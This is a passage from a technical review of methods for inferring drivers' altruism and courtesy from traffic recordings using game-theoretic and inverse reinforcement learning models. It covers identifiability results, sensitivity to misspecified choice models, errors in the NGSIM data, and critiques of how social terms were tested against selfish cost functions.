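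Villin and Dimitrakakis use a rank condition to state how different the partners have to be. For each partner and each action Ana could take, the observer lists the probabilities of all the situations that might follow. The unknowns are how much Ana values each situation with each partner, so ten situations and two partners make 20 unknowns. The condition is that these lists give 19 independent equations. They then determine the values except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect Ana's choices. If Ben and Carla react to Ana in the same way, Carla's equations repeat Ben's and the condition fails.

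If Ana is selfish, this determines her rewards up to a constant. If she is altruistic, her behaviour also depends on what Ben wants, so any uncertainty about his rewards carries over to hers. Every agent therefore has to appear in two sufficiently different groups. For two-person encounters, three people can be enough: Ana with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Ana with Carla.

The same recordings also determine the altruism levels if the observer doesn't know them. Suppose Ben hates braking, while Carla doesn't mind braking but hates having another car close by. A considerate Ana would treat them differently, but a private taste for wide gaps would give her no reason to. An observer who assumed the wrong altruism level would have to compensate by changing Ana's intrinsic rewards, and the change that worked for Ben would be wrong for Carla. The observer could try changing Ben's rewards instead, but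 those rewards also have to explain Ben's own choices.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agents know each other's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who are familiar with one another.
- An agent's altruism level is the same towards everyone.
- An agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the situation and the agent's own action.
- The agents play a quantal response equilibrium, all with the same amount of noise, and the observer knows their exact probabilities of choosing each action.

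Villin and Dimitrakakis also state that this equilibrium is unique for given rewards. That is not true in general, since the merge example had two equilibria. The proof doesn't depend on uniqueness, though, because it starts from what the agents did.

### Tests on random games and in a simulated kitchen

The rank condition is hard to check in practice, so Villin and Dimitrakakis tested whether several groups help when the data are limited. They generated random games with three players, 512 situations and five actions, drew altruism levels between −5 and 5, and recorded 200 runs of 1,000 steps. The players came from a pool of four agents, which gives four possible groups of three. Their best method first estimates how each agent behaves, then looks for rewards under which this behaviour is close to a noisy best response. The table gives the error in the estimated altruism levels, scaled so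 that a random guess has an expected error of 1.

| Method | Error with four groups | Error with one group |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate behaviour first, then rewards | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Solve for an equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards | 0.040 | 0.059 |

The total number of recordings was the same in both columns. For the behaviour-first method, the error in the intrinsic rewards was also about seven times as large with one group. Two existing methods, which can only use one group, had altruism errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

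The equilibrium method did well even with one group, which is consistent with the theorem. One group can't guarantee the right answer, but prior assumptions about which rewards are plausible can still lead to a good guess. The method was less reliable in games with four players, where it got worse as the number of recordings increased. It also took about 100 minutes per game, compared with six for the other method.

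In a second test, based on the video game *Overcooked*, two of three simulated chefs shared a kitchen on each shift. One chef got a reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it, and one for both. All three were selfish or slightly spiteful, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. When all 1,000 runs came from one pair of chefs, the error was 0.076 for altruism and 0.225 for intrinsic rewards. Dividing the 1,000 runs among the three possible pairs reduced the errors to 0.008 and 0.016.

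The chefs and the players in the random games all followed the theory's equilibrium, so these tests show what is possible when people behave as assumed. In additional tests, behaviour was hard to interpret when it was very random or almost perfectly consistent, and altruism estimates depended more on the method's settings than reward estimates did.

### Altruism in very large populations

In a mean field game, everyone responds to the average of a population so large that no individual noticeably affects it. Researchers use these games to study traffic congestion and overfishing. In *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level*, Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026) studied a version where selfish agents treat the average as given, while altruistic agents act as though their own choices shifted it. They proved that an observer can recover the altruism level from one group's equilibrium behaviour.

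In equilibrium, each agent's effort at a given moment is $kx + b$, where $x$ is the agent's own state, such as the wealth they have gained from a shared fishery. The slope $k$ shows how costly effort is to the agent, and $b$ shows how altruistic they are, because it is zero for a completely selfish agent. Cao and colleagues simulated 100 agents with an altruism level of 0.1 and recorded them at 1,000 time steps. The method recovered the cost of effort almost exactly, and its estimates of altruism became more precise as they repeated the observation up to 50 times. The simulated agents followed the formula exactly, which real people would not.

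The observer has to know a lot beforehand, including how effort changes an agent's state and how heavily the agents' costs depend on their own state and on the population average. Cao and colleagues assume that a regulator sets these two weights and therefore knows them. Without that knowledge the method would fail, because altruism affects behaviour only through its product with the weight on the average. For example, an altruism level of 0.1 with a weight of 1 leads to the same behaviour as a level of 0.2 with a weight of 0.5. The observer also has to see both states and actions, and all agents have to share one altruism level and play the equilibrium.

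Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs*, proved that in a broader class of mean field games, different costs can produce exactly the same movement of the population. An observer therefore cannot always identify the costs, even knowing how agents' actions affect their states. The proof's conditions cover, for example, vehicles whose forward and sideways motion do not affect each other. Doubling every penalty on these vehicles' sideways motion, including the one on steering effort, would not change how they move. An observer therefore could not tell from recordings how much drivers care about sideways motion relative to forward progress.

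### One encounter per driver

Traffic recordings provide very little of what these proofs require. A camera above a road usually films a driver once, with one partner, for a few seconds. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted ten parameters per vehicle to recordings with a median length of 7.9 seconds from four intersections in Washington, D.C. At ten frames per second, this is about 80 time steps, compared with a million in the kitchen test.

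Their cost function has no social term, but it has a weight on avoiding crossing traffic. To find out which parameters the recordings could determine, they varied each one across its search range for 120 vehicles. The weight on avoiding crossing traffic was not identifiable for 71% of the 55 vehicles that had a crossing partner. Changing it by a factor of 100 typically made no measurable difference to how well the model matched the vehicle's path, because few of the recorded vehicles came close enough to a conflict for the weight to matter. The weight on keeping a gap to the car in front was easier to determine, but still not identifiable for 21% of the 28 vehicles that were following another one. A single encounter often contains too little information to determine how cautious a driver is, let alone how much of that caution is for someone else's benefit.

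Khakpour and colleagues also refitted their model with a joint cost for all drivers, which gives each driver a social weight of 1. In cross-validation, this model's average position error was 0.32 metres larger than the selfish game's. The difference was statistically significant, but small relative to the selfish game's average error of 7.42 metres on a separate set of vehicles. When the other weights can adjust, replacing complete selfishness with equal concern for everyone has little effect on predicted paths.

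Studies usually separate the two by assuming that drivers weigh their own interests identically and differ only in the weight they give to others' interests. Li and colleagues allow personal weights to vary in their merging model, but their example gives two highway drivers the same personal weights and uses only social orientation to explain why one makes room and the other does not. Wang and colleagues estimated individual drivers' weights on egoism, courtesy and confidence from single encounters at a roundabout. In one encounter, both cars travelled at moderate speeds, and the method classified both drivers as egoistic. The estimates converged as more of an encounter was observed, but this only shows that one combination of the three weights fitted best. A driver might choose a moderate speed for a reason that none of the three represents.

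The gap example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose three drivers all have a social weight of 0.5 but would choose different gaps if they considered only themselves: 7 metres for a driver in a hurry, 10 for a typical driver and 13 for a cautious one. A researcher assumes that all three would choose 10.

| Driver | Gap the driver leaves | Estimated social weight | Equivalent SVO angle |
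|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 11.3 m | 0.15 | 9° |
| Typical | 13.3 m | 0.50 | 27° |
| Cautious | 15.3 m | 1.14 | 49° |

The researcher would report one nearly egoistic driver and one prosocial driver, although all three care equally about Ben. Models that explain yielding by risk alone can make the opposite error.

Pooling data from many drivers can help if the aim is only to estimate an average. If all merging drivers had the same cost function and the same social weight, video of one on-ramp would in effect show one person interacting with hundreds of others. Measuring individual differences requires repeated observations of the same driver, for example in an instrumented car over several weeks or in a simulator where the researcher can control how the other cars react.

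Even then, strangers in traffic don't know each other's preferences. Zhao and colleagues point out that a driver has to estimate how much effort the other will put into their shared interests. Villin and Dimitrakakis exclude such learning. A kind driver who knows nothing about Ben and Carla would leave both the same gap, based on what most people like, and would be hard to distinguish from someone who simply prefers wide gaps. Encounters are therefore most informative when the other driver's needs are visible, as with a learner or someone stuck at the end of an on-ramp.

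### When the model of choice is wrong

Identifiability proofs assume that the researcher has the right model of how people choose, but some errors in this model do little harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed which departures from the standard models lead to wrong conclusions about what a person wants, and found that a wrong noise level does not. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such an error only rescales the reward, without changing how a person ranks their options.

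Estimates of social weights are more vulnerable to error. If a study fixes Ana's own costs at typical values, the fit can't shrink them to account for erratic choices, so it changes the social weight instead. The selfish but erratic Ana from the fitting example would appear to have a social weight of about 0.47, even with unlimited recordings. Similarly, if Ben is selfish and half as consistent as the researcher assumes, his estimated costs will be half their true size, and Ana's concern for them will seem twice as great as it is.

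When the noise level is uncertain, assuming too much noise is safer than assuming too little. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested combinations of true and assumed consistency in simulated grid worlds and found that slightly underestimating a demonstrator's consistency did less damage than overestimating it. With few recordings, underestimating it gave the best results.

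Mistakes about foresight can be much more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between the true and the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all possible behaviour in the same order. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in either the discount rate or the assumed effects of actions can lead to a distance of about 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60° between the two reward functions. The cause is potential shaping, which adds bonuses and deductions that cancel at only one discount rate. At any other rate they leave a remainder, which outweighs everything else in the reward if the bonuses are large enough.

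This is a worst case over all possible reward functions. A driving model with a handful of fixed features allows few arbitrary bonuses, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is still among them. But such a model can still make a similar mistake if its planning horizon is too short. Suppose Ana slows down early because she can see that she would otherwise have to brake hard in four seconds. A model with a one-second horizon can't represent this selfish reason. If slowing down early also helps Ben, the model may attribute it to courtesy.

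Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too found that tiny errors in the model of choice can cause very large errors in the inferred reward, but only by constructing a person whose behaviour deviates at exactly the recorded actions. For better-behaved cases they proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big].$$

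Here $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true weights, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the assumed ones. The number $c$ is the minimum curvature of the log-probability of a choice as the weights change. A researcher therefore has to reduce the divergence to a quarter of its value to halve the guaranteed limit on the typical error in the weights.

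Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control over events or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a model to imitate them. The players often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the one trained on the players.

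The bound is weakest in the cases that matter most for courtesy research. If fear of a collision and concern for Ben rise together as the gap shrinks, shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes the probability of any choice. The curvature $c$ is then close to zero, and the bound permits a very large error. When the two motives overlap completely, as in the gap example, $c$ is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the true weights are identifiable. Their experiments also estimated only one unknown number at a time, such as the position of the landing pad, so an error in the model of choice could not appear as a trade-off between two motives.

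## Do social terms fit recorded traffic better than selfish costs?

In two tests on NGSIM recordings, a model with a social term predicted drivers' behavior better than one without, although the recordings can't show whether drivers were being kind or cautious. Both tests also gave the social model more freedom to adapt to the data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from counting other people's costs.

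### 153 lane changes in California

Sun and colleagues fitted two cost functions to the same 100 lane changes on Interstate 80. The selfish one had the five features introduced at the start, for speed, jerk, steering, progress towards the target lane and closeness to other cars. The last two were

$$f_{\text{goal}} = e^{d_g/w}, \qquad f_{\text{close}} = \sum_i e^{-d_i},$$

where $d_g$ is the distance to the target lane, $w$ is the width of a lane and $d_i$ is the distance to each surrounding car. The second cost function had the same five features plus the courtesy term. The term covered only the driver coming up behind in the target lane, and the model treated all other vehicles as moving obstacles.

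Sun and colleagues planned a trajectory with each cost function for each of the 53 held-out lane changes, then measured its average distance from the driver's actual path. The trajectories planned with courtesy were closer. They also left more room for the driver behind, and in the illustrated example, the courteous car merged along a smoother curve than the selfish one. The researchers plot the errors without giving numbers, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

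The courtesy term helped with the 53 lane changes outside the first 100, so it contains some information about how people change lanes on this road and doesn't merely fit quirks of the first 100. But it could have helped for reasons unrelated to the other driver's inconvenience, because the selfish model may have been a weak baseline. If the distances are in metres, which the paper does not specify, the closeness feature is 0.007 for a car 5 metres away and 0.00005 for one 10 metres away, so a driver with this cost function has almost no reason to prefer a gap of 10 metres to one of 5. A selfish penalty that fell more slowly with distance might also have produced the longer gaps, but Sun and colleagues fixed the rate and didn't test others.

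They also don't say which of their three baselines they used for the recordings or how they set the weights in the following driver's cost function. Both choices affect the courtesy term.

### Reading the weights as motives

The fitted weights were:

| Feature | Selfish cost function | With the courtesy term |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the target lane | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deviation from the speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
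| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Rate of steering | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | – | 98,900 |

The paper labels the weight on jerk "acc", for acceleration, but defines the feature as jerk. The weight on the distance to the target lane is 1 in both columns, so only the relative sizes of the weights are meaningful.

For the same 100 lane changes, adding courtesy divided the weight on speed by about 106 and multiplied the weight on jerk by about 116. If the weights are read as motives, the first column suggests that these drivers are in a hurry and don't much mind a rough ride, while the second suggests that they care about smoothness and hardly at all about speed.

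The ratio of the speed weight to the jerk weight fell by a factor of about 12,000. This change doesn't depend on the features' units, but the ratio itself does, so a weight of 20,800 on speed and 580 on jerk doesn't mean that drivers care 36 times as much about speed.

One likely reason for the change is that the features overlap. In their simulations, Sun and colleagues gave both drivers cost functions that penalised deviations from a desired speed. If they did the same here, a merging driver who goes slowly loses speed herself and also slows the driver behind her. A large weight on his lost speed can then have much the same effect as a weight on hers. The model needs one of these weights to explain why she keeps moving, and the fit with courtesy may have shifted the weight from her lost speed to his.

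The weight on closeness is just as hard to interpret. If courtesy had shown up in the selfish model as fear of other cars, adding a courtesy term should have lowered this weight. It rose by about 50% relative to the weight on reaching the target lane, but fell by a factor of about 77 relative to the weight on jerk.

This undermines the inference from better predictions to people trying to be courteous. It doesn't make the second cost function worse at prediction, since the weights can be right in combination even if they're misleading individually. A simple check would be to refit both models to random halves of the 100 lane changes and see whether the weights stay roughly the same. Sun and colleagues report a single set of weights for each model, without margins of error.

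### Social value orientation in 92 merges

Schwarting and colleagues tested SVO on 92 merges from on-ramps into congested traffic, also from NGSIM. In their simplest model, each driver plans the best trajectory for themselves and assumes everyone else will keep to their lane. The other three models are games in which the drivers respond to each other. The first makes all drivers egoistic, the second gives a driver the fixed SVO that works best for that merge, and the third continually updates the estimated SVO during the merge.

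The researchers report the mean squared error in position relative to the simplest model. The last column below shows this error recalculated relative to the selfish game.

| Model | Error relative to the simplest model | Error relative to the selfish game |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 1.000 | 1.056 |
| Selfish game | 0.947 | 1.000 |
| Game with the best fixed SVO | 0.821 | 0.867 |
| Game with a continually estimated SVO | 0.753 | 0.795 |

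The 25% reduction in error reported in the paper's abstract compares the last model with the first, so it includes the benefit of modelling interaction at all. Compared with the selfish game, the reduction is about 20%. Both figures are for squared error, which exaggerates differences in distance. The typical distance between predicted and actual positions (the root mean squared error) fell by about 11% relative to the selfish game.

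Even this smaller improvement doesn't show that drivers care about each other, because the selfish game had no parameter that it could adjust to each driver. Take the three drivers from the earlier example, who prefer gaps of 7, 10 and 13 metres, but suppose now that none of them cares about anyone else. A selfish model that assumes 10 metres for everyone has squared errors of 9, 0 and 9, or 6 on average. Now add the other driver's cost as before, so that the total is

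$$\tfrac12(x-10)^2 + \tfrac{w}{2}(x-20)^2,$$

and choose the social weight $w$ separately for each driver. Weights of −0.23, 0 and 0.43 reproduce the three gaps exactly, so the error falls to zero. A researcher would report one competitive driver, one egoistic driver and one moderately prosocial driver, although all three are selfish. A selfish model with a preferred gap fitted to each driver would predict just as well.

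Testing the model on a later part of the same encounter wouldn't necessarily expose the mistake. A driver who likes a 13-metre gap at the start will probably still like one a few seconds later, so a model with the false social weight will keep predicting the gap correctly.

The way Schwarting and colleagues estimated SVO also gave it an advantage. One of their two methods gives the most weight to the angle whose predicted trajectory is closest to the recorded one, so it tunes the angle to almost the same measure that the test uses. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants accurate predictions, but any other adjustable number would also benefit from being tuned this way.

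In the same recordings, merging drivers were more likely to be competitive than drivers who weren't merging (p < 0.002). However, a driver whose on-ramp is about to end has a selfish reason to push in. Unless the reward function fully captures that urgency, the model will attribute some of it to a desire to come out ahead of the other driver.

### Courtesy at roundabouts

Wang and colleagues took 219 pairs of cars at three roundabouts from a different dataset, INTERACTION. In each pair, one car was trying to enter the roundabout while the other was already driving round it. The model gave each driver a weight on egoism, one on courtesy (a wish not to disturb the other driver's original plan) and one on what the researchers call confidence (a preference for situations in which the other driver's response is predictable). They measured confidence by the difference in probability between the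 other driver's most likely response and the next most likely one.

At the roundabout that supplied 168 of the pairs, entering drivers had to stop at a stop sign. Courtesy was their dominant motive 49% of the time, compared with 27% for egoism and 23% for confidence. Circulating drivers had priority, but courtesy was still their dominant motive 43% of the time, compared with 46% for egoism. Wang and colleagues conclude that people show considerable courtesy, even towards drivers without the right of way.

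This conclusion depends heavily on how courtesy is defined. An entering driver who obeys the stop sign leaves the circulating driver's plans undisturbed, and so gets a high courtesy reward just for following the law. At a second American roundabout, where the sign only required drivers to give way, the share for courtesy among entering drivers was lower, at 31%. Such a drop would be expected if the measure partly reflected obedience to traffic law.

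The model often treats fast driving by circulating drivers as courteous, because a car that leaves the roundabout sooner lets the entering car in sooner. In one encounter, the entering car braked almost to a standstill while the circulating car went through at high speed. The method classified both drivers as courteous, although a circulating driver who was just in a hurry would have done the same.

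The shares also differed between countries. At a German roundabout with the same kind of sign as the second American one, courtesy accounted for only 14% of entering drivers' time and confidence for 51%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to culture, but they had only about 25 pairs from each of these two roundabouts, and layout or traffic volume could also explain it.

The prediction results are less favourable to courtesy than the shares suggest. The table compares each model's squared error in position, one second ahead, with that of a purely egoistic driver model.

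| Model | Entering drivers | Circulating drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy only | 4.2% larger | 10.7% larger |
| Confidence only | 3.6% larger | 54.0% larger |
| Estimated mixture, starting mainly from egoism | 18.8% smaller | 0.1% larger |
| Estimated mixture, starting from equal weights | 16.1% smaller | 7.6% larger |
| Estimated mixture, starting from the observed shares | 18.9% smaller | 3.4% smaller |

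A purely courteous model fit both entering and circulating drivers worse than a purely selfish one. Mixed models fit entering drivers better than the selfish model, whatever weights the estimation started from. For circulating drivers, a mixed model fit better only when the estimation started from weights that the researchers had estimated from recordings of the same kind of encounter.

The absolute differences are small. For entering drivers, the egoistic model's squared error one second ahead was 0.112, or a typical error of about 33 centimetres if positions are in metres. The best mixture reduced this typical error by about 3 centimetres. One second is a short prediction time, and a wrong model's errors would have more time to grow over longer predictions.

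The mixture cut the squared error by 60% in cases where courtesy strongly dominated. Wang and colleagues selected these cases as the encounters in which their own method put a weight of more than 0.9 on courtesy for at least half of the time. A better fit from a model with courtesy is to be expected here, because the cases were chosen as ones that courtesy explained best.

Like Schwarting and colleagues, Wang and colleagues compared a model that adapts to each driver with a selfish model that does not. Wang and colleagues gave their selfish model fixed weights on efficiency, comfort and safety. If they had estimated those weights for each driver, the comparison would have shown whether the social terms improved the fit beyond what varying the selfish weights could achieve.

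Drivers entering the stop-sign roundabout seemed more courteous than those already on it, while drivers merging onto the highway in the NGSIM data seemed more competitive than others. The situations differ, since a driver at a stop sign has to wait and one on a ramp is running out of road. The two studies also define concern for others differently, so these findings don't contradict each other, but they give reason not to treat either as a measure of character.

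### Fitting the politeness factor

MOBIL's politeness factor $p$ offers a simpler comparison, because setting it to zero gives the selfish model. Values in the literature vary, and researchers often choose them by judgement. *Driving Intention Recognition and Lane Change Prediction on the Highway* (2019) cites a value of 0.2 from earlier analysis of real lane changes but uses 0.35, treating $p$ as a parameter to tune to normal traffic in each region. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* draws each simulated vehicle's value from a normal distribution around a typical value. It does not fit $p$ to its recordings because they contain too few lane changes and because errors in the fitted car-following model would add to the uncertainty.

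*Evaluation of the Energy Efficiency in a Mixed Traffic with Automated Vehicles* (Gong, Guo and colleagues, 2018) found both positive and negative values of $p$ in a much larger set of lane changes. It used recordings from 98 cars driven in Michigan with sensors that measured the distance and relative speed of the vehicle in front. The recordings included 31,654 lane changes in which another vehicle cut in ahead of one of these cars on a straight road. This made the car with the sensors the new follower, whose inconvenience matters most. Most values of $p$ were between −1 and 1, with a small number near −2 and 2.

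The sensors could not see the old follower, so Gong and colleagues left that driver out. They also set the threshold for changing lanes to zero, which reduces the rule to

$$G_{\text{self}} + p\,G_{\text{new}} > 0.$$

This is an inequality, so one lane change gives only a limit on $p$. Gong and colleagues don't explain how they obtained single values. The obvious method is to replace the inequality with an equals sign, which gives $p = -G_{\text{self}}/G_{\text{new}}$. The four rows below use invented accelerations, in metres per second squared, to show how this method can go wrong.

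| Gain of the driver changing lanes | Gain of the new follower | What the lane change implies | Value with an equals sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.0 | $p$ is below 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | $p$ is above −0.6 | −0.6 |
| −0.6 | 1.0 | $p$ is above 0.6 | 0.6 |
| −0.6 | −1.0 | $p$ is below −0.6 | −0.6 |

A completely selfish driver would make the lane changes in the first two rows, since both benefit that driver, but the calculation would give a politeness factor of 0.6 in one case and −0.6 in the other. Only the last row requires a negative value, because the driver changes lanes even though this leaves both drivers worse off. Taken literally, the negative value means that this driver accepts a loss to make someone else brake. A more natural explanation is that they need the other lane for a turn, which MOBIL's accelerations don't capture.

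The sign of these estimates is therefore poor evidence of spite or politeness. To estimate $p$ properly, a researcher also needs cases where drivers stayed in their lane. A driver who gives up a gain of 0.6 because someone else would lose 1.0 has a politeness factor of at least 0.6, assuming that the driver considered the lane change and that it would have been safe.

In *Predicting highway lane-changing maneuvers*, Khelfa, Ba and Tordeux (2022) used highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways from 2017 and 2018. From roads with two lanes in each direction, they took 371 cars moving left to overtake, 489 moving back to the right and more than 8,000 staying in their lane. Drivers in Germany must overtake on the left, so their version of the lane-changing rule considers only the follower in the left lane. A polite driver avoids cutting in front of that follower when overtaking and gets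 out of the follower's way when moving back.

The fitted politeness factor was 0.53 for overtaking and 0.64 for moving back, which would mean that these drivers gave someone else's acceleration more than half the weight of their own. But both estimates had a standard deviation of 0.27, and Khelfa and colleagues allowed only values from 0 to 1, which ruled out negative values in advance. Numbers picked at random from that range have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so the recordings barely narrowed down the overtaking value.

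The researchers fitted seven parameters at once, and at least one besides politeness had a wide range. The desired speed for drivers in the right lane was estimated at 63 metres per second (about 227 kilometres per hour), with a standard deviation of 21, although the cars' average speed was 32 metres per second. Many combinations of parameters probably predict lane changes about equally well, so a fit may include a high politeness factor even if the drivers were not courteous.

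Khelfa and colleagues then tested MOBIL on data they hadn't used for fitting, repeating the split 1,000 times. MOBIL misclassified 9.9% of the cars in the right lane and 6.1% of those in the left, based on a single observation two seconds before a car crossed the line between the lanes. Predicting that nobody would change lanes would have been wrong about 14.5% and 7.5% of the time, respectively. MOBIL missed more than half of the lane changes in each direction.

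A small neural network that used the same distances and speed differences made errors of 5.1% and 4.2%. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability, also did better than MOBIL, with errors of 6.3% and 4.8%. Neither model has a cost function or an explicit term for other drivers' interests. MOBIL's rule therefore fails to use much of the information in these measurements. Khelfa and colleagues did not refit MOBIL with $p$ set to zero, so their results don't show whether the politeness term helped.

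### Errors in the NGSIM recordings

The NGSIM tests also depend on how accurately the dataset records what drivers did. Cameras on a tall building filmed the traffic, and software extracted each vehicle's position at every tenth of a second. The 2005 recordings from Interstate 80 contain 5,648 vehicles in three periods of about 15 minutes each, on roughly 500 metres of road.

Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, found that about 10% of the accelerations in the 2005 highway recordings exceeded 3 metres per second squared in either direction. The recorded speeds also tended to jump between favoured values about 0.7 metres per second apart. If the recordings were taken literally, all the drivers would have to share the same preferred speeds and accelerate or brake hard to switch between them.

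Much of the trouble comes from calculating speed and acceleration out of positions. If each position has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma_x$, and measurements are $\Delta t$ apart, the errors in speed and acceleration have standard deviations of

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sigma_x}{\sqrt2\,\Delta t}, \qquad \sigma_a = \frac{\sqrt6\,\sigma_x}{\Delta t^2}.$$

With $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds, a position error of 10 centimetres becomes a speed error of 0.7 metres per second and an acceleration error of 24 metres per second squared, far more than any car's brakes can produce. Differentiating once more to get jerk raises the error to about 160 metres per second cubed. Researchers therefore have to smooth the data. Thiemann and colleagues averaged positions over about half a second, speeds over one second and accelerations over four seconds, and gave nearby measurements more weight.

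Smoothing also removes real movements. A driver who brakes sharply for one second to let someone in will appear to slow gently over several seconds. The amount of smoothing affects how much jerk each recorded manoeuvre seems to contain, and therefore the fitted weight on jerk. That weight rose from 580 to 67,000 when Sun and colleagues added courtesy, and they don't describe any smoothing.

Other errors are systematic. The recordings of Interstate 80 came from seven cameras, and the original researchers cropped the pictures so that each camera's view would begin where the last one ended. Coifman and Li (2024), in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras*, found that most neighbouring views overlapped by a few pixels, each covering about 15 centimetres of road. The dataset includes the overlap twice, so cars seem to speed up as they pass from one camera to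 the next, and the gap between two cars on either side of a boundary looks too long. The scale of the pictures also differed between cameras, by up to 5% in some lanes.

*Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) compared the dataset with the original video and found problems at almost every shockwave, a band of braking that travels backwards through dense traffic. Drivers decide whether to open or close a gap at these moments, so the errors are concentrated where accuracy matters most for studying courtesy. *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* (Coifman and Li, 2017) reports that no amount of cleaning or interpolation of the published data can correct all the errors.

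Selfish and social models are fitted to the same flawed recordings, so random errors don't automatically favour either one. Systematic errors could favour the social model, because its extra feature gives it another way to fit them. Sun and colleagues' held-out lane changes wouldn't reveal this, because they came from the same highway. If the extra feature had helped the model fit the false accelerations between cameras, it would have helped the model predict those in the test set too.

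Coifman and Li tracked the vehicles in the video of the first 15-minute period again by hand. Their version covers a 14% longer distance, includes 472 vehicles that the original left out, and removes the false bursts of speed between cameras. Anyone can therefore repeat part of the tests on better data. But the new version keeps the original sideways positions, so the recorded shape and timing of lane changes are no more accurate than before.

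### What a fair comparison needs

A selfish model should have as much freedom as the social model it is compared with. If the social model has a sixth feature, the selfish model should have one too, such as a penalty for having a car close behind or unpredictable drivers nearby. If the social model estimates an angle for each driver, the selfish model should also estimate something for each driver from the same observations, such as a preferred gap or speed. The same applies to prediction tests with IPV, another angle estimated for each driver.

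The models also need the same freedom in how consistently drivers choose. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) models whether drivers cooperate during lane changes involving automated and human-driven vehicles. For each of three kinds of pairing, it estimates one level of consistency for drivers who change lanes and another for those affected by the change. Without such estimates, a social weight may improve the fit only by making up for erratic choices, as in the earlier example with Ana.

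In the intersection study by Khakpour and colleagues, which comes closer to giving both models equal freedom, selfish costs predicted slightly better than a joint cost. This is evidence against the idea that drivers care about strangers as much as about themselves. It can't show whether drivers give strangers a smaller weight, such as 0.2, because the researchers tested only the two extremes.

Newer prediction systems can show that a social measure is useful without comparing it with selfish costs. *SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) estimates each surrounding driver's SVO from recent movements and passes it to a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into plausible trajectories step by step. On NGSIM and highD, the system predicted more accurately than existing methods, and updating the SVO during the encounter helped. However, the social part of its reward formula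 includes safe distances and considerate lane changes, which a cautious driver would also value. To show that concern for others explained the improvement, Zhou and colleagues would have to test the system with an equally detailed estimate of each driver's selfish preferences in place of the SVO.

The test should also use drivers who are not in the fitting data. In dense traffic, one driver can merge and then let somebody else in a few seconds later. If a researcher assigns encounters to the fitting and test sets at random, the same driver may end up in both. Splitting the data by driver prevents this, and testing on a different road also guards against errors peculiar to one set of cameras. When a model has a separate parameter for each driver, the researcher has to estimate it from the beginning of an encounter and score only the predictions for what follows.

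Testing the models on new drivers in familiar situations is still not enough, because fear of a collision and concern for Ben can lead a driver to leave the same gap in every merge. The test also has to include situations where the two motives lead to different behavior, such as the slow queue past a side road. A researcher could fit both models to highway merges and then, without changing any weights, use them to predict who stops short of the junction. A selfish model that had learned only to avoid collisions would predict that drivers close up and block the junction. If the social model correctly predicted how often drivers leave it clear, that would be much better evidence of concern for others than a closer match to another set of lane changes.

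## Estimating one driver's social weight during an encounter

A self-driving car can't tell from a social weight fitted to thousands of lane changes whether the driver beside it will make room. Several research groups therefore estimate that driver's weight during the encounter, from the few seconds of movement the car has seen so far. Most keep the rest of the cost function as they fitted it to earlier recordings.

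### Three candidates for Ben

Zhao and colleagues draw candidate IPVs at random between −90° and 90° and solve the game between the two drivers once for each candidate. This gives the path that a driver with that IPV would have taken. Schwarting and colleagues do much the same with SVO angles. If $d_k$ is the distance between the path predicted for candidate $k$ and the driver's actual path, the candidate's likelihood is

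$$L_k = e^{-d_k^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ says how far a driver is likely to stray from the predicted path even when the candidate is right. Dividing each likelihood by their sum turns them into probabilities, which give an estimate and its uncertainty:

$$p_k = \frac{L_k}{\sum_j L_j}, \qquad \hat\lambda = \sum_k p_k \lambda_k, \qquad s = \sqrt{\sum_k p_k(\lambda_k - \hat\lambda)^2}.$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the candidate social weight, SVO or IPV. The car then solves the game again with $\hat\lambda$ to predict the next few seconds and repeats the procedure when new observations arrive.

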